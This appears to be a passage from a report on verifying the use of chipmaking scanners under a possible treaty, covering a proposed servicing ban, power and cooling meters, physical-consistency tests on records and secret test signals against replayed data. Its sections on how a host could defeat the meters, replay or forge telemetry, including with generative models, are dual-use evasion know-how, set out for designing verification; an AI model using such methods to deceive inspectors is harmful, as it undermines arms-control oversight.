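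Supporters want to reduce China's output of AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that a ban on new sales is not enough, because the scanners already in China could run indefinitely with maintenance. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) adds that Beijing uses front companies to get around rules aimed at particular firms, and that American toolmakers face stricter limits than their foreign competitors. According to IO+, yields at Chinese fabs (the share of chips that work) would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. IO+ gives no source for this estimate, and the secondary market could slow the decline.

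Opponents of the bill doubt that the machines would stop. In IO+, critics predict that Chinese fabs will take scanners apart, modify them and copy them. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) quotes a pseudonymous lithography veteran, Lithos Graphein, who thinks the tools would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and mine the machines' data. The Dutch government objects that the bill overrides its right to set its own export rules. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, argues that fixed deadlines would weaken the president in negotiations with allies.

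Published arguments about a servicing ban mostly concern chip output, money and sovereignty, and hardly cover records. Yet a ban would end most of the visits, parts orders and software updates that let anyone outside China check what these scanners are doing, and ASML's remote data would probably go too. In June, Baumgartner (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which also names DUV light sources among the components that officials must consider for control, so Cymer's pulse counts could be lost as well. Losing this evidence may be acceptable to a country that wants only to slow China's chipmaking, but a country that hopes to negotiate a verified limit later would face several hundred scanners with unknown parts and software, and possibly new owners.

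The latest version of the bill is milder, requiring companies to get American permission to service restricted tools but not imposing an outright ban. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Senator Tim Scott had approved adding the bill to the annual defence package, the last such approval it needed from lawmakers. The final text had not yet appeared, and both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century. The Dutch prime minister planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

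How much servicing continues will depend on how officials handle licence applications. Baumgartner's June amendment also replaced denial with a licence requirement, but a later clause told officials to review service applications "under the same standard" as exports, which faced a presumption of denial. If the final text keeps that clause, the licence requirement could amount to a ban in practice.

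If officials approve most applications, the licences could add to the evidence, because each would give the American government a dated record of which machine needed work and where. A treaty body would want the same data directly from the vendor, since China would not accept an account that came only from Washington. The Dutch or American government could also make sharing service records a condition of each licence, but if the condition were too strict, fabs would turn to independent engineers.

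If servicing ends, ASML should use its last visits to record the serial numbers, software version and counter readings of every scanner it can reach. Later inspectors would have a baseline, though it would become less useful with each part the fabs replaced.

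## Metering power and cooling independently

The verifier can install an electricity meter without the vendor's help, use it on Chinese-made scanners as well as ASML's, and keep it running after foreign engineers stop coming. Whether the verifier can count wafers from the meter's readings depends on how much more power a scanner draws while printing than while waiting. Nobody appears to have published a way to check a scanner's output from its power use. The available power figures come mostly from efforts to save energy, and nearly all are for EUV machines.

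### What a scanner draws

An EUV scanner uses a little over a megawatt. ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024) gives an estimate from around 2017 of 1.3 MW for an EUV system with its support facilities. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives a 2025 measurement of 5.5 kWh per wafer pass for the NXE:3800E, which is 1.21 MW at its rated speed of 220 wafers an hour.

*Shining brighter* (Van Gerven, 2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy TechInsights that one scanner uses up to 10.2 GWh of electricity a year, an average of 1.16 MW. For high-NA tools, the newest EUV machines, the estimate is 12.2 GWh, or 1.39 MW.

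The split of this power among the laser, scanner, vacuum pumps and cooling is not public, although ASML's design specifications now include a breakdown. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) estimates that generating the EUV light takes about 1 MW. That would leave roughly 200 kW for everything else, but the estimates may not count the same equipment. ASML's engineers found that much of their 1.3 MW went into cooling the system and handling hydrogen, and some of that cooling and hydrogen handling serves the light source.

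Chinese fabs use DUV scanners, for which no comparable figure seems to be available. Their power use must be much lower than that of EUV scanners, because an excimer laser wastes far less energy than a tin plasma. A fab could cheaply provide a figure by metering one immersion scanner for a week and publishing its power use while printing, waiting and in standby.

### Printing, idle and standby

A scanner is idle when it is ready to print but has no wafer, and in standby when it has shut down some of its systems to save energy. If it draws $P_p$ while printing and $P_i$ while idle, its energy use over a period $T$ is

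$$E = P_i\,T + (P_p - P_i)\,t$$

where $t$ is the time spent printing. An inspector who knows both power levels can solve this for $t$ and multiply by the scanner's speed to get wafers. If the two levels are almost equal, a small error in either one swamps the answer, and the meter shows only that the machine was on.

The best public evidence on the difference comes from TSMC, which worked with its suppliers on an energy-saving mode for EUV scanners. The mode cuts a scanner's power by 44% while active and its yearly energy use by about 8%, so it is probably active about 18% of the time. That would fit a scanner that prints for roughly 80% of the day. TSMC does not explain how the mode works. TrendForce relays a guess that the scanner switches to low power when no wafers are waiting, instead of continuing to draw full power.

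If that guess is right, an older EUV scanner draws almost as much power idle as printing, so its meter is nearly useless for counting. The saving mode would make the meter much more useful. A treaty could require the mode during every declared idle period, so that any hour at full power would have to be explained by printing or something else, such as calibration.

TSMC is considering a similar mode for DUV scanners, which suggests that they also waste a good deal of power while waiting.

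### An example with numbers

Suppose an EUV scanner draws 1,210 kW while printing 220 wafers an hour. In the saving mode it draws 44% less, about 680 kW. The host declares 12 hours of printing in a day but prints for 15. The table also covers a scanner without the saving mode, assumed to draw 1,150 kW while idle.

| | As declared | As it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hours printing | 12 | 15 |
| Wafer passes | 2,640 | 3,300 |
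| Electricity with the saving mode | 22,680 kWh | 24,270 kWh |
| Electricity without it | 28,320 kWh | 28,500 kWh |
| Average rise in cooling-water temperature, with the saving mode | 7.7 °C | 8.2 °C |

With the saving mode, the three hidden hours add 7% to the day's electricity, which an ordinary commercial meter would detect. Without it, they add 0.6%, which a small change in the idle load could easily explain.

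The last row comes from the cooling water. Almost all the electricity a scanner uses ends up as heat, and most of that heat leaves in water. The verifier can calculate how much from

$$Q = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the flow in kilograms a second, $c$ is the heat capacity of water (4.19 kJ per kilogram per degree), and $\Delta T$ is the difference in temperature between the water going in and the water coming out. Suppose 25 kg of water a second carries away 85% of the scanner's heat, and the rest goes into the air. Each degree of temperature rise then represents about 105 kW of heat. The water warms by 9.8 °C while the scanner prints and by 5.5 °C while it is idle.

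Cooling gives a rougher estimate than electricity. If the temperature sensors are wrong by 0.1 °C, the daily estimate is off by about 120 wafer passes, and a 2% error in the flow adds about 200. An electricity meter accurate to 0.5% would be off by about 50. These errors matter most when the verifier gets only daily totals. With hourly readings, it can count the hours at the higher level, and a constant sensor error has little effect.

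The cooling reading is valuable because it is hard to falsify along with the electricity reading. A host that runs a second, unmetered cable to the scanner still has to remove the heat. To hide that heat, it would also need to install a second set of pipes or interfere with the water sensors.

### Where to put the meters and how often to read them

An EUV scanner probably has several power feeds on more than one floor, because the drive laser is usually below the scanner. Metering each feed separately gives more information than metering only the total.

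On a DUV scanner, the laser's power feed is the most informative one to meter. Suppose, for illustration, that the laser draws 30 kW while firing and the rest of the machine draws a steady 100 kW. The example scanner's laser fires for a third of the time spent on each wafer, so it adds an average of 10 kW. If 5% of the exposures were hidden, they would account for less than 0.5% of the whole machine's energy use but 5% of the energy the laser uses for firing. The discharge-cable coil described earlier would still give a better count, because it registers every pulse.

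| Where the meter goes | What it can show | Useful reading interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's main feed | Whether the machine is on; hours of printing if idle power is much lower | One minute |
| Laser's feed | Firing time; possibly single wafers | One second |
| Cooling-water loop | Total heat, whatever cable the power came through | One to ten minutes |
| Hydrogen line (EUV only) | Whether the source vessel is in operation | One hour |

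On the example DUV scanner, each field takes about 60 milliseconds to expose, so detecting individual fields would take about 100 readings a second. The scanner processes a wafer every 18 seconds, so one reading a second should be enough to show the pause between wafers. A box of 25 wafers takes seven and a half minutes. One reading a minute would distinguish one box from the next if the scanner paused between them, but a busy scanner may not pause.

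These intervals assume that the power drawn from the feed changes as quickly as the light does. However, power supplies store energy and smooth out short bursts, and the amplifiers of an EUV drive laser may keep running between fields. Only a test on a real machine would settle whether single wafers are visible in the power readings. The cooling water responds even more slowly, because the pipes and the machine take time to warm up and cool down.

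### Installing the meters

Some current sensors are rings that open and close around a cable, so electricians can fit them without cutting it. To calculate power, the meter also needs the voltage on each of the supply's three phases, measured at the same instant as the current. The voltage connections require contact with live parts, so electricians should fit them during planned maintenance. An unplanned power cut could ruin the wafers inside the scanner and take it out of production while engineers recalibrate it.

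The sensors, voltage connections and meter should share one sealed cabinet with its own signing module, as the pulse meters would. Inspectors can check the installation with a portable reference meter and a heater of known power. For example, switching on a 50 kW heater should raise the meter's reading by 50 kW. If the reading rises by only two-thirds of that, one of the three sensors is probably missing or faulty.

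The inspectors then need a baseline for each scanner. They would watch it print a few boxes of wafers, leave it idle, put it into standby, and record the power and temperatures in each state. Both sides would sign the results. Because the dose affects how long the laser fires, the test should include layers with high and low doses.

A fab would probably refuse to let anyone cut into its cooling pipes, since a leak near a scanner could be very expensive. Ultrasonic flow meters can clamp onto the outside of a pipe instead, and temperature sensors can sit on its surface under insulation. Hydrogen is harder to meter because it is explosive, and a fab would want its own gas supplier to fit any meter. The fab would also object to releasing 100 readings a second, which would give clues about the dose just as pulse timings do, so the meter should release only hourly energy totals and the number of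 wafers.

### How a host could defeat them

A host could inflate the baseline by running a hidden heater while inspectors measure the scanner. A 50 kW heater would raise the verifier's estimate of normal consumption by 1,200 kWh a day. The host could then remove the heater and use that energy to print for another 2.3 hours a day, about 500 wafer passes, without exceeding the expected daily total. Hourly readings would expose this, because the scanner would now draw less than its baseline in both states. Inspectors should also repeat the test without notice.

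A host that moved a scanner to a secret site could leave a megawatt of heaters in its place. The heaters would produce plausible electricity and cooling readings, so someone also has to visit the machine.

Legitimate energy-saving upgrades have the same effect as the hidden heater. ASML's reported energy per wafer fell from 5.9 to 5.5 kWh in a year, and Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* reports that TSMC has cut the power use of its EUV tools by 24% but has not disclosed how. If energy per wafer fell by the same 24% and the verifier still used the old figure, a host could print 32% more wafers with the expected amount of electricity. Van Gerven describes an American project to replace the drive laser with a type that could make the source ten times as efficient, which would make every earlier baseline useless.

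ASML lists sleep modes, warmer cooling water and hydrogen reuse among its energy measures. Warmer water saves power in the fab's chillers but does not affect the heat calculation, which uses the water's rise in temperature and not its starting temperature. Hydrogen reuse would cause a meter on the supply line to undercount the gas flowing through the machine, because the same gas would pass through several times. The verifier should repeat the baseline test after any declared upgrade, and treat an unexplained fall in idle power as a sign of an undeclared upgrade.

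Vacuum pumps and chillers use a lot of energy and may serve several tools, which makes it harder to measure one scanner's use. Keen, Bailey and colleagues (2011), in *Considerations for cost of ownership in EUV lithography*, attribute about 30% of a typical fab's energy use to vacuum equipment. Dividing a shared pump's power among the machines would require assumptions that the host could influence. It is better to meter only the cables and pipes that serve a single scanner. Inspectors would have to trace these by hand, and might find an undeclared scanner in the process.

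A meter won't measure backup power that enters between it and the scanner. Fabs keep batteries and generators for power cuts, so the meter should go on the last stretch of cable before the scanner, after every point where backup power can enter.

### Power accounting in AI data centres

Baker and colleagues propose similar accounting for AI data centres. The operator declares the computing it has done, and trusted computers rerun parts of that work to check the declaration. Sensors such as power meters estimate the total amount of computing, so that undeclared work shows up as a surplus. Baker and colleagues see this as a way to monitor chips already in use, but note that researchers cannot yet reliably predict how much power a given AI task should use on given hardware, and that suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still need development.

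Comparing a declaration with a metered total also applies directly to scanners, whose power use should be easier to predict than an AI chip's. An AI chip can run any program, whereas a scanner repeats much the same motions for every wafer, and inspectors can time those motions themselves. But scanners are harder to check in two ways. An idle AI chip uses only a small part of its full power, while an EUV scanner would still use more than half even in TSMC's saving mode. The verifier also cannot rerun a month of exposures to check the host's declaration.

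Power data is also less useful for finding hidden scanners than for finding hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues include power monitoring among the ways to locate undeclared AI chips, because thousands of chips in an ordinary building use an unusual amount of electricity. A fab already uses a lot of electricity, and EUV scanners account for only about 11% of it, according to Flaherty's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography*. By that figure, a fab with 20 EUV scanners would draw about 220 MW, and one undeclared EUV scanner would add about 0.5%, while an undeclared DUV scanner would add even less.

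## Testing whether records are physically consistent

Pulse, parts and power meters measure a scanner's total work, but its records contain many other readings. Printing a wafer warms the lens, uses up laser gas and makes the machine correct its own alignment. These readings are physically linked, so a host that changes one has to change the others to match. The changed readings also have to be consistent with some measurements the host does not control, such as weather data.

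Consistency tests look for readings that don't match each other. Nobody appears to have published such tests for scanner records. The statistical methods below are standard, the replay test comes from control engineering, and the links between scanner readings come partly from lithography papers and partly from general knowledge of the machines. The application of these methods to a treaty is this report's inference, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a source is cited.

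### What nuclear inspectors found in North Korea and South Africa

Nuclear inspectors have tested two national declarations in this way, with opposite results. In May 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon laboratory where the work had taken place and sampled the plutonium and the waste.

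Separated plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has grown back reveals the date of separation. Leaving out the much slower decay of americium, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after $t$ years is

$$\frac{N_{\text{Am}}}{N_{\text{Pu}}} = e^{\lambda t} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{14.3}$$

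The ratio is 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Samples from a single operation should all have the same age, but the IAEA's samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the declared plutonium.

These results showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing, because the size of a batch can't be judged well from traces on a surface. To find out, the agency asked to visit two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency never established how much plutonium was missing.

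South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium. The material came from a pilot plant that had run from the late 1970s until 1990, and the IAEA had to judge whether the plant had produced more than South Africa admitted. Inspectors went through the plant's old operating and accounting records. The uranium-235 that entered the plant should equal the amount that left it:

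$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Here $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the masses of the feed, the enriched product and the depleted leftovers (tails), and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy.

Such a discrepancy can have an innocent cause, because small errors in old measurements can shift the balance a lot. A plant that takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium receives about 711 kg of uranium-235, and nearly all the uranium leaves as tails. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the recorded share of uranium-235 in the tails puts the balance off by about 10 kg, and the IAEA treats 25 kg as enough for a weapon.

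In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The IAEA then examined the former weapons programme as well. After more work on the enrichment plant's records, it reported that September that the declared amount of uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa had concealed the uranium's purpose, but the declared quantity was still plausible. Mislabelled AI processors would likewise pass a test that checked only whether the quantities were consistent.

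### Links between a scanner's readings

The temperature of the projection lens is one of the most useful links between records, because it depends on what the scanner has printed recently. The lens absorbs a little of the light, warms up and distorts the image. *Characterization and control of dynamic lens heating effects under high volume manufacturing* (2011) explains that newer illumination patterns worsen the distortion by concentrating light on small parts of the lens, and that ASML's scanners can compensate.

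A patent, *Method and apparatus for predicting aberrations in a projection system*, describes calculating the change in temperature step by step from the power of the beam, and then the distortion from the temperature. The simplest calculation of this kind is

$$T_k = T_{k-1}\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} + G P_k \left(1 - e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\right)$$

where $T_k$ is how far the lens is above its resting temperature at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, $P_k$ is the beam's power, $G$ is the eventual warming for each watt, and $\tau$ is the time the lens takes to lose about 63% of its extra heat.

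Suppose $\tau$ is 10 minutes and the host claims that the scanner was idle for half an hour. The lens should have only 5% of its extra heat left, so the next wafer should need almost no correction. If the scanner had printed until a minute before reporting resumed, the lens would still have 90% of that heat. The host could hide this by letting the lens cool for half an hour before turning reporting back on, but it would need an hour-long gap in reporting to hide half an hour of printing.

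The scanner can also measure the distortion. *Prediction of lens heating induced aberration* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed updating the heating model with measurements taken at each wafer swap. In a simulation of an ArF (193 nm) lens, this reduced the largest prediction error by 68% under one kind of illumination and 76% under another. The difference between the predicted and measured distortion would give a verifier a useful test value for every wafer.

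A lens also absorbs more light as the total energy that has passed through it grows, according to Mayer's *Reducing Lens Heating Effects on High Mileage Projection Lenses*. An old scanner whose lens absorbs unusually little light might have a false exposure history, although the host could also have replaced the lens.

The light in EUV scanners heats the wafer. Toolhally, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics*, explain that the wafer expands while friction holds it against the small pillars that support it, so its shape depends on the order of earlier heating as well as the current temperature. In their simulations, adding a neural network to a standard linear model made its predictions of the deformation much more accurate. The dependence on earlier heating makes a false record harder to invent, but the verifier also needs a better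 model to check records.

Several other links deserve a check:

- **Laser gas.** The fluorine in a DUV laser's gas gradually reacts with the chamber, so the laser needs a higher voltage to produce the same light. The voltage drops when the laser receives fresh gas. The record should therefore rise and fall in step with pulses and gas deliveries.
- **Wafer tables.** ASML's TWINSCAN machines have two tables, so that the scanner can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Each table has its own slight unevenness, which changes slowly as the supporting pins wear, and consecutive wafers should normally alternate between the two. If a host deleted a single pass, two wafers from the same table would appear side by side.
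- **Air pressure.** Pressure affects how air bends light, so scanners measure it and adjust. A fab keeps its cleanroom at slightly higher pressure than the air outside, so the readings should still follow the weather.
- **Alignment.** Before exposing a wafer, the scanner measures marks from an earlier layer and shifts the new pattern to fit. If another scanner printed the earlier layer slightly to the left, that error should reappear in the corrections. A host that invents a pass on one machine then has to invent matching corrections on others.

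Other tools later measure the width of the printed lines and how well the layers line up. These results depend on dose, focus and alignment, so a verifier could compare them with the scanner's record. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) describes a model that predicts the thickness of thin films from the deposition machine's sensor readings. It uses 30 readings, chosen from more than 1,000, to predict thickness on 804 production wafers, which a separate instrument measured afterwards.

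Film deposition differs from lithography, but a verifier could train a similar model on wafers that inspectors had watched and then look for wafers that fit it badly. Like the film study, the verifier should keep wafers from the same lot together when dividing the data into training and test sets, because similar wafers in both would make the model look better than it is.

| Reading | What it should match | How an inspector could get the comparison |
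|---|---|---|
| Lens or mirror corrections | Dose and exposures over the previous minutes or hours | Scanner data, with a heating model from the vendor |
| Laser voltage | Pulses and gas changes | Laser maker's service data; gas supplier's deliveries |
| Wafer height | The two tables' patterns | Scanner data, which the fab would want to keep on site |
| Air pressure | Local weather | Public weather station or the inspector's own barometer |
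| Alignment corrections | Errors in the layer below | Records of the other scanner |
| Line width and layer position | Dose, focus and alignment | Measuring tools, often from another maker |
| Mains frequency | The frequency of the whole power grid | The inspector's own recorder, plugged in anywhere on the grid |

Weather and power-grid data are the easiest to obtain for comparison, because the inspector needs no cooperation from the fab. The most informative comparisons need the scanner's internal data, which is secret and bulky. For scale, Mahesh and colleagues describe a machine tool whose force, vibration and sound sensors produced 143 MB in two minutes, while its high-speed camera produced 110 GB.

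The raw data, like the exposure records, should therefore stay in the fab, with only its hashes in the signed log. The verifier could run its program there on a computer that both sides have examined, and only the test results would leave the fab.

### Tests on stored records

To find replayed data, the verifier can search for repeated segments. A program can find exact copies in one pass by hashing each wafer's height readings and looking for duplicate hashes. A careful host would add noise to the copies, so the program should also subtract the pattern common to all wafers and calculate the correlation between the remaining random parts.

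If each wafer has 1,000 independent readings, the correlation between two wafers with genuine records will average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. The example scanner makes 1.4 million passes a year, which gives about a trillion pairs, so chance alone could produce a correlation as high as about 0.22. If a host mixed old readings with an equal amount of new noise, the correlation with the original would still be 0.71. To bring it down to 0.22, the host would have to make new noise 95% of the variation, which amounts to inventing data instead of replaying it.

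Invented readings may have the wrong noise. The verifier can compare the spread of the readings, and how closely each one resembles the one before, with data that inspectors watched the scanner produce. Numbers that people make up also tend to have uneven last digits. If a record has $E$ expected cases of each last digit and $O_d$ actual cases of digit $d$, the test is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E)^2}{E}$$

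A chi-squared test can check whether the last digits of a sensor's readings are evenly distributed. If the digits are random, the statistic exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. Suppose a technician types 1,000 false readings and avoids round numbers, so that 0 and 5 each appear 60 times as the last digit and every other digit appears 110 times. The statistic is then 40, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The test would miss false readings generated by a competent program, and genuine readings can fail it if the sensor rounds its output, so the verifier needs to know how the last digits from each sensor are normally distributed.

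Two different streams give a stronger test than one alone. If $x$ is the laser's power and $y$ the temperature of the cooling water, their correlation at a delay of $\ell$ readings is

$$r(\ell) = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_x \sigma_y}\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_{t+\ell} - \bar{y})$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, and $n$ the number of pairs. The correlation should peak at the few minutes that heat takes to reach the water. If the host replaces the laser's record with another day's, the peak should disappear. With one reading for each of the 3,840 passes in a day, chance produces correlations of about 0.016, so even a weak link of 0.1 would stand out. Both streams may drift slowly for unrelated reasons, so the verifier should remove the trends first.

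Alpay and Başaran showed on AI chips that an independent check can catch a fault that comparing runs misses. They introduced a fault that recurred identically in every run, so the runs matched, but checking the output against a separate calculation showed an error about 100 times the normal level. For a different calculation, they set the tolerance at three times the largest error measured in correct runs. Inspectors could calibrate a scanner's tolerances in a similar way.

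Change detection looks for the day when a relationship shifted. For a daily value $x_n$, such as laser pulses per kilowatt-hour, with a normal average $\mu$, the verifier keeps a running sum:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - \mu - k\right)$$

The allowance $k$ offsets ordinary variation, and the test raises an alarm when the running sum $S_n$ passes a limit $h$. A second sum watches for falls. With $k$ at half a standard deviation and $h$ at five, the test detects a shift of one standard deviation after about ten readings on average and raises a false alarm about once in 465 readings. This works only if the host starts cheating after the baseline period, because a host that has cheated from the beginning produces no change to detect.

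The power grid can date a record. Grid frequency wanders slightly around 50 or 60 cycles a second, and every socket on the same grid sees almost the same pattern. Forensic examiners use it to date audio recordings that contain mains hum. A verifier would time the voltage cycles at the scanner's electricity meter to get a frequency $f_t$ for each second, and slide that series along its own grid record $g_t$ to find the shift $\ell$ with the smallest average difference:

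$$D(\ell) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(f_t - g_{t+\ell}\right)^2$$

The frequency pattern in a genuine meter record should match the grid's frequency record best with no time shift. If the host replays last Tuesday's meter data, the best match will be last Tuesday. The fab's backup power system may regenerate the current and remove the grid's pattern, so inspectors would have to check for this first. The test catches replayed data but does little against invented data, because the host can measure the live frequency and write it into a false record. A test based on air pressure has the same weakness.

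### A secret signal in the controls

The tests above examine whatever data the host provides. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a more active approach for industrial control systems, in which the operator adds a small random signal to the machine's commands and checks that its effects appear in the sensor readings. Recorded data will contain the effects of an old signal instead of the current one. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, surveys this approach. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, Sinopoli compares a replay attack to intruders replaying security video during a break-in.

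The detector starts from a model that predicts each reading. If $z_i$ is the difference between reading $i$ and its prediction, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the normal spread of these differences, the detector adds up the last $T$ of them:

$$g_k = \sum_{i=k-T+1}^{k} z_i^{\mathsf T}\, \mathcal{P}^{-1} z_i$$

The test raises an alarm when $g_k$ exceeds a limit $\eta$. With $m$ sensors and no attack, $g_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $mT$. The false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is the probability that $g_k$ exceeds $\eta$ when nothing is wrong, and the detection rate $\beta$ is the probability that it does so during an attack. Raising $\eta$ lowers both rates.

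Without the secret signal, this detector often fails against replay, because recorded readings have the same statistics as live ones. If the model's errors die away over time, its predictions come to match the recording, and $\beta$ falls to $\alpha$. The detector then does no better than an alarm that goes off at random.

Now let the operator add a random signal with an average of zero and covariance $Q$, which describes its size. During a replay, the average of $g_k$ rises to

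$$mT + 2T\,\mathrm{tr}\left(C^{\mathsf T} \mathcal{P}^{-1} C\,\mathcal{U}\right), \qquad \mathcal{U} = \mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{U}\mathcal{A}^{\mathsf T} + B Q B^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $B$ describes how commands move the machine, $C$ describes how the sensors measure that movement, and $\mathcal{A}$ describes how quickly errors in the model's estimate decay. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

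The signal also makes the machine less accurate. Control engineers measure performance by a cost $J$ that combines errors with the effort of correcting them. The signal raises it to

$$J' = J + \mathrm{tr}\left[(V + B^{\mathsf T} S B)\,Q\right]$$

where $V$ is the penalty on effort and $S$ comes from the design of the best controller. Both the rise in $g_k$ and the extra cost are proportional to $Q$, so doubling the signal's variance doubles both.

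The table shows this calculation for one sensor and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, assuming that successive differences are independent. The first column gives the increase in the variance of $z$ during a replay.

| Increase in variance during a replay | Relative cost | Detection rate with 100 readings | Detection rate with 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 49% | Almost 100% |
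| 100% | 10 | 97% | Almost 100% |

A weak signal is enough if the verifier can wait. A chemical plant operator needs an alarm in seconds, but a treaty body can take days. At one reading per wafer, the example scanner would produce 10,000 readings in less than three days. Longer windows also reduce false alarms. Across 343 such scanners, windows of 100 wafers would give about 13 false alarms a day, while windows of 10,000 would give about one every eight days.

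The published test closest to a scanner involves a machine tool. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) used a software emulation of a Siemens controller and automatically varied the strength of the signal. In each of 40 trials, the attacker replayed old position readings while reversing the controller's commands, and the detector, set to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, raised an alarm one time step after the attack began.

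Their results also show where a stronger signal stops being worthwhile. Raising the cap on its variance from 0.25 to 1 cut the average delay from about 16 steps to one, but also made the loss of accuracy 2.7 times as large. Raising the cap to 4 made the loss another 15 times as large without shortening the delay. A scanner positions wafers to within nanometres, so the strongest acceptable signal would be far weaker than for a machine tool, and only the vendor could determine its strength.

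A broken sensor can also set off the chi-squared detector. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) therefore pairs it with a second detector that checks only whether the readings correlate with the secret signal. In its simulations of a sensor fault, the chi-squared detector raised an alarm but the correlation detector did not, because the readings still contained the signal. In treaty verification, this would help distinguish faulty equipment from replay.

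All of this research assumes that an honest operator adds the signal and an outsider falsifies the readings. In a fab, the host is the operator, so it could calculate the correct response and add it to false data. Liu, Mo and Johansson note that later researchers found the original scheme fails against an attacker who knows the physical system this well.

### Ordering test exposures at random

For a scanner, the random signal could be a set of small changes in dose that the host cannot predict. The fields at the edge of the wafer suit this purpose, because they yield few or no chips. A test could take five steps:

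1. The module sends a checkpoint, which fixes all earlier records.
2. The verifier sends a random number. It selects a wafer due for printing within the next half hour, 20 of its edge fields, and whether each gets 2% more or 2% less light.
3. The scanner's software applies the changes.
4. The module and the pulse meter record the exposures, and another tool later measures the printed lines.
5. The verifier checks whether the changes appear in all of these measurements.

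For the last step, let $s_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for each field and $d_i$ the percentage by which its measured dose differs from normal. The verifier calculates

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i d_i$$

$D$ should be about 2 if the scanner made the changes and about zero if the data is a recording. With 20 fields and an ordinary variation of 1% in each measurement, the standard deviation of $D$ is 0.22. A limit of 1 is 4.5 standard deviations from either value, so about three genuine tests in a million would fail and about three replays in a million would pass.

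The test adds almost nothing to the fab's costs. If the fab used a separate test wafer, it would lose 18 seconds a day, or about 0.03% of the example scanner's passes.

The host will know the changes as soon as the scanner does. The module could keep them secret only by altering the dose itself, which would give it control over production that a host would reject, so the verifier has to rely on measurements that are hard to falsify within half an hour. If the scanner changes the dose by changing its speed, the pulse meter should record longer or shorter bursts. The printed lines should also be slightly wider or narrower, and an inspector could measure them on the wafer months later.

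A successful test shows that a working scanner is present and that the module is receiving live data at that moment. The test would expose the removal of a scanner to a secret site. It provides little evidence about the previous night, when the host could have printed undeclared wafers while reporting was off.

The verifier can also test records without adjusting the scanner or changing production, by choosing wafers at random after their records are in a checkpoint. Inspectors would measure those wafers again and compare the results with the original readings.

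Researchers have extended the secret-signal idea to other equipment. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) covers machines whose response is not proportional to the command. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to machines that steer by camera. A camera watching a scanner could use a simpler version, in which a lamp on the module's panel flashes in a random pattern that should appear in the live pictures.

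### Forging records with simulators and generative models

A skilled host could generate new telemetry instead of replaying old telemetry. It could train a model on its own archive, while the verifier would have only the data that the host and vendor agreed to share. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (Banad and Sharif, 2026) describes chipmaking data as scarce and proprietary. That scarcity would hinder the verifier's detectors more than the host's forgeries.

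Some of the tools for forging consistent records already exist. *FaultDiffusion* (2025) describes a generative model that learns normal sensor readings from industrial equipment, then learns to imitate faults from a few examples. Such a model could help a host fake a convincing breakdown to explain a gap in its records. *A Temporal Convolutional Network with Multi-Head Attention Model* (2026) presents a fast approximation of a factory simulation that includes lithography. The simulation tracks batches of wafers on a scale of minutes, which is far too coarse for faking sensor data but close to the detail needed for false wafer histories. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) cites earlier studies in which generative networks produced false readings that escaped detection.

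Banad and Sharif's article, an opinion piece with no new measurements, also gives a general reason to expect mistakes in forged records. A model trained on past data learns what the data looked like rather than the physics behind it. When a worn part or a new supplier changes the process, the real data shifts but the synthetic data does not, so a forged month would resemble the previous month too closely.

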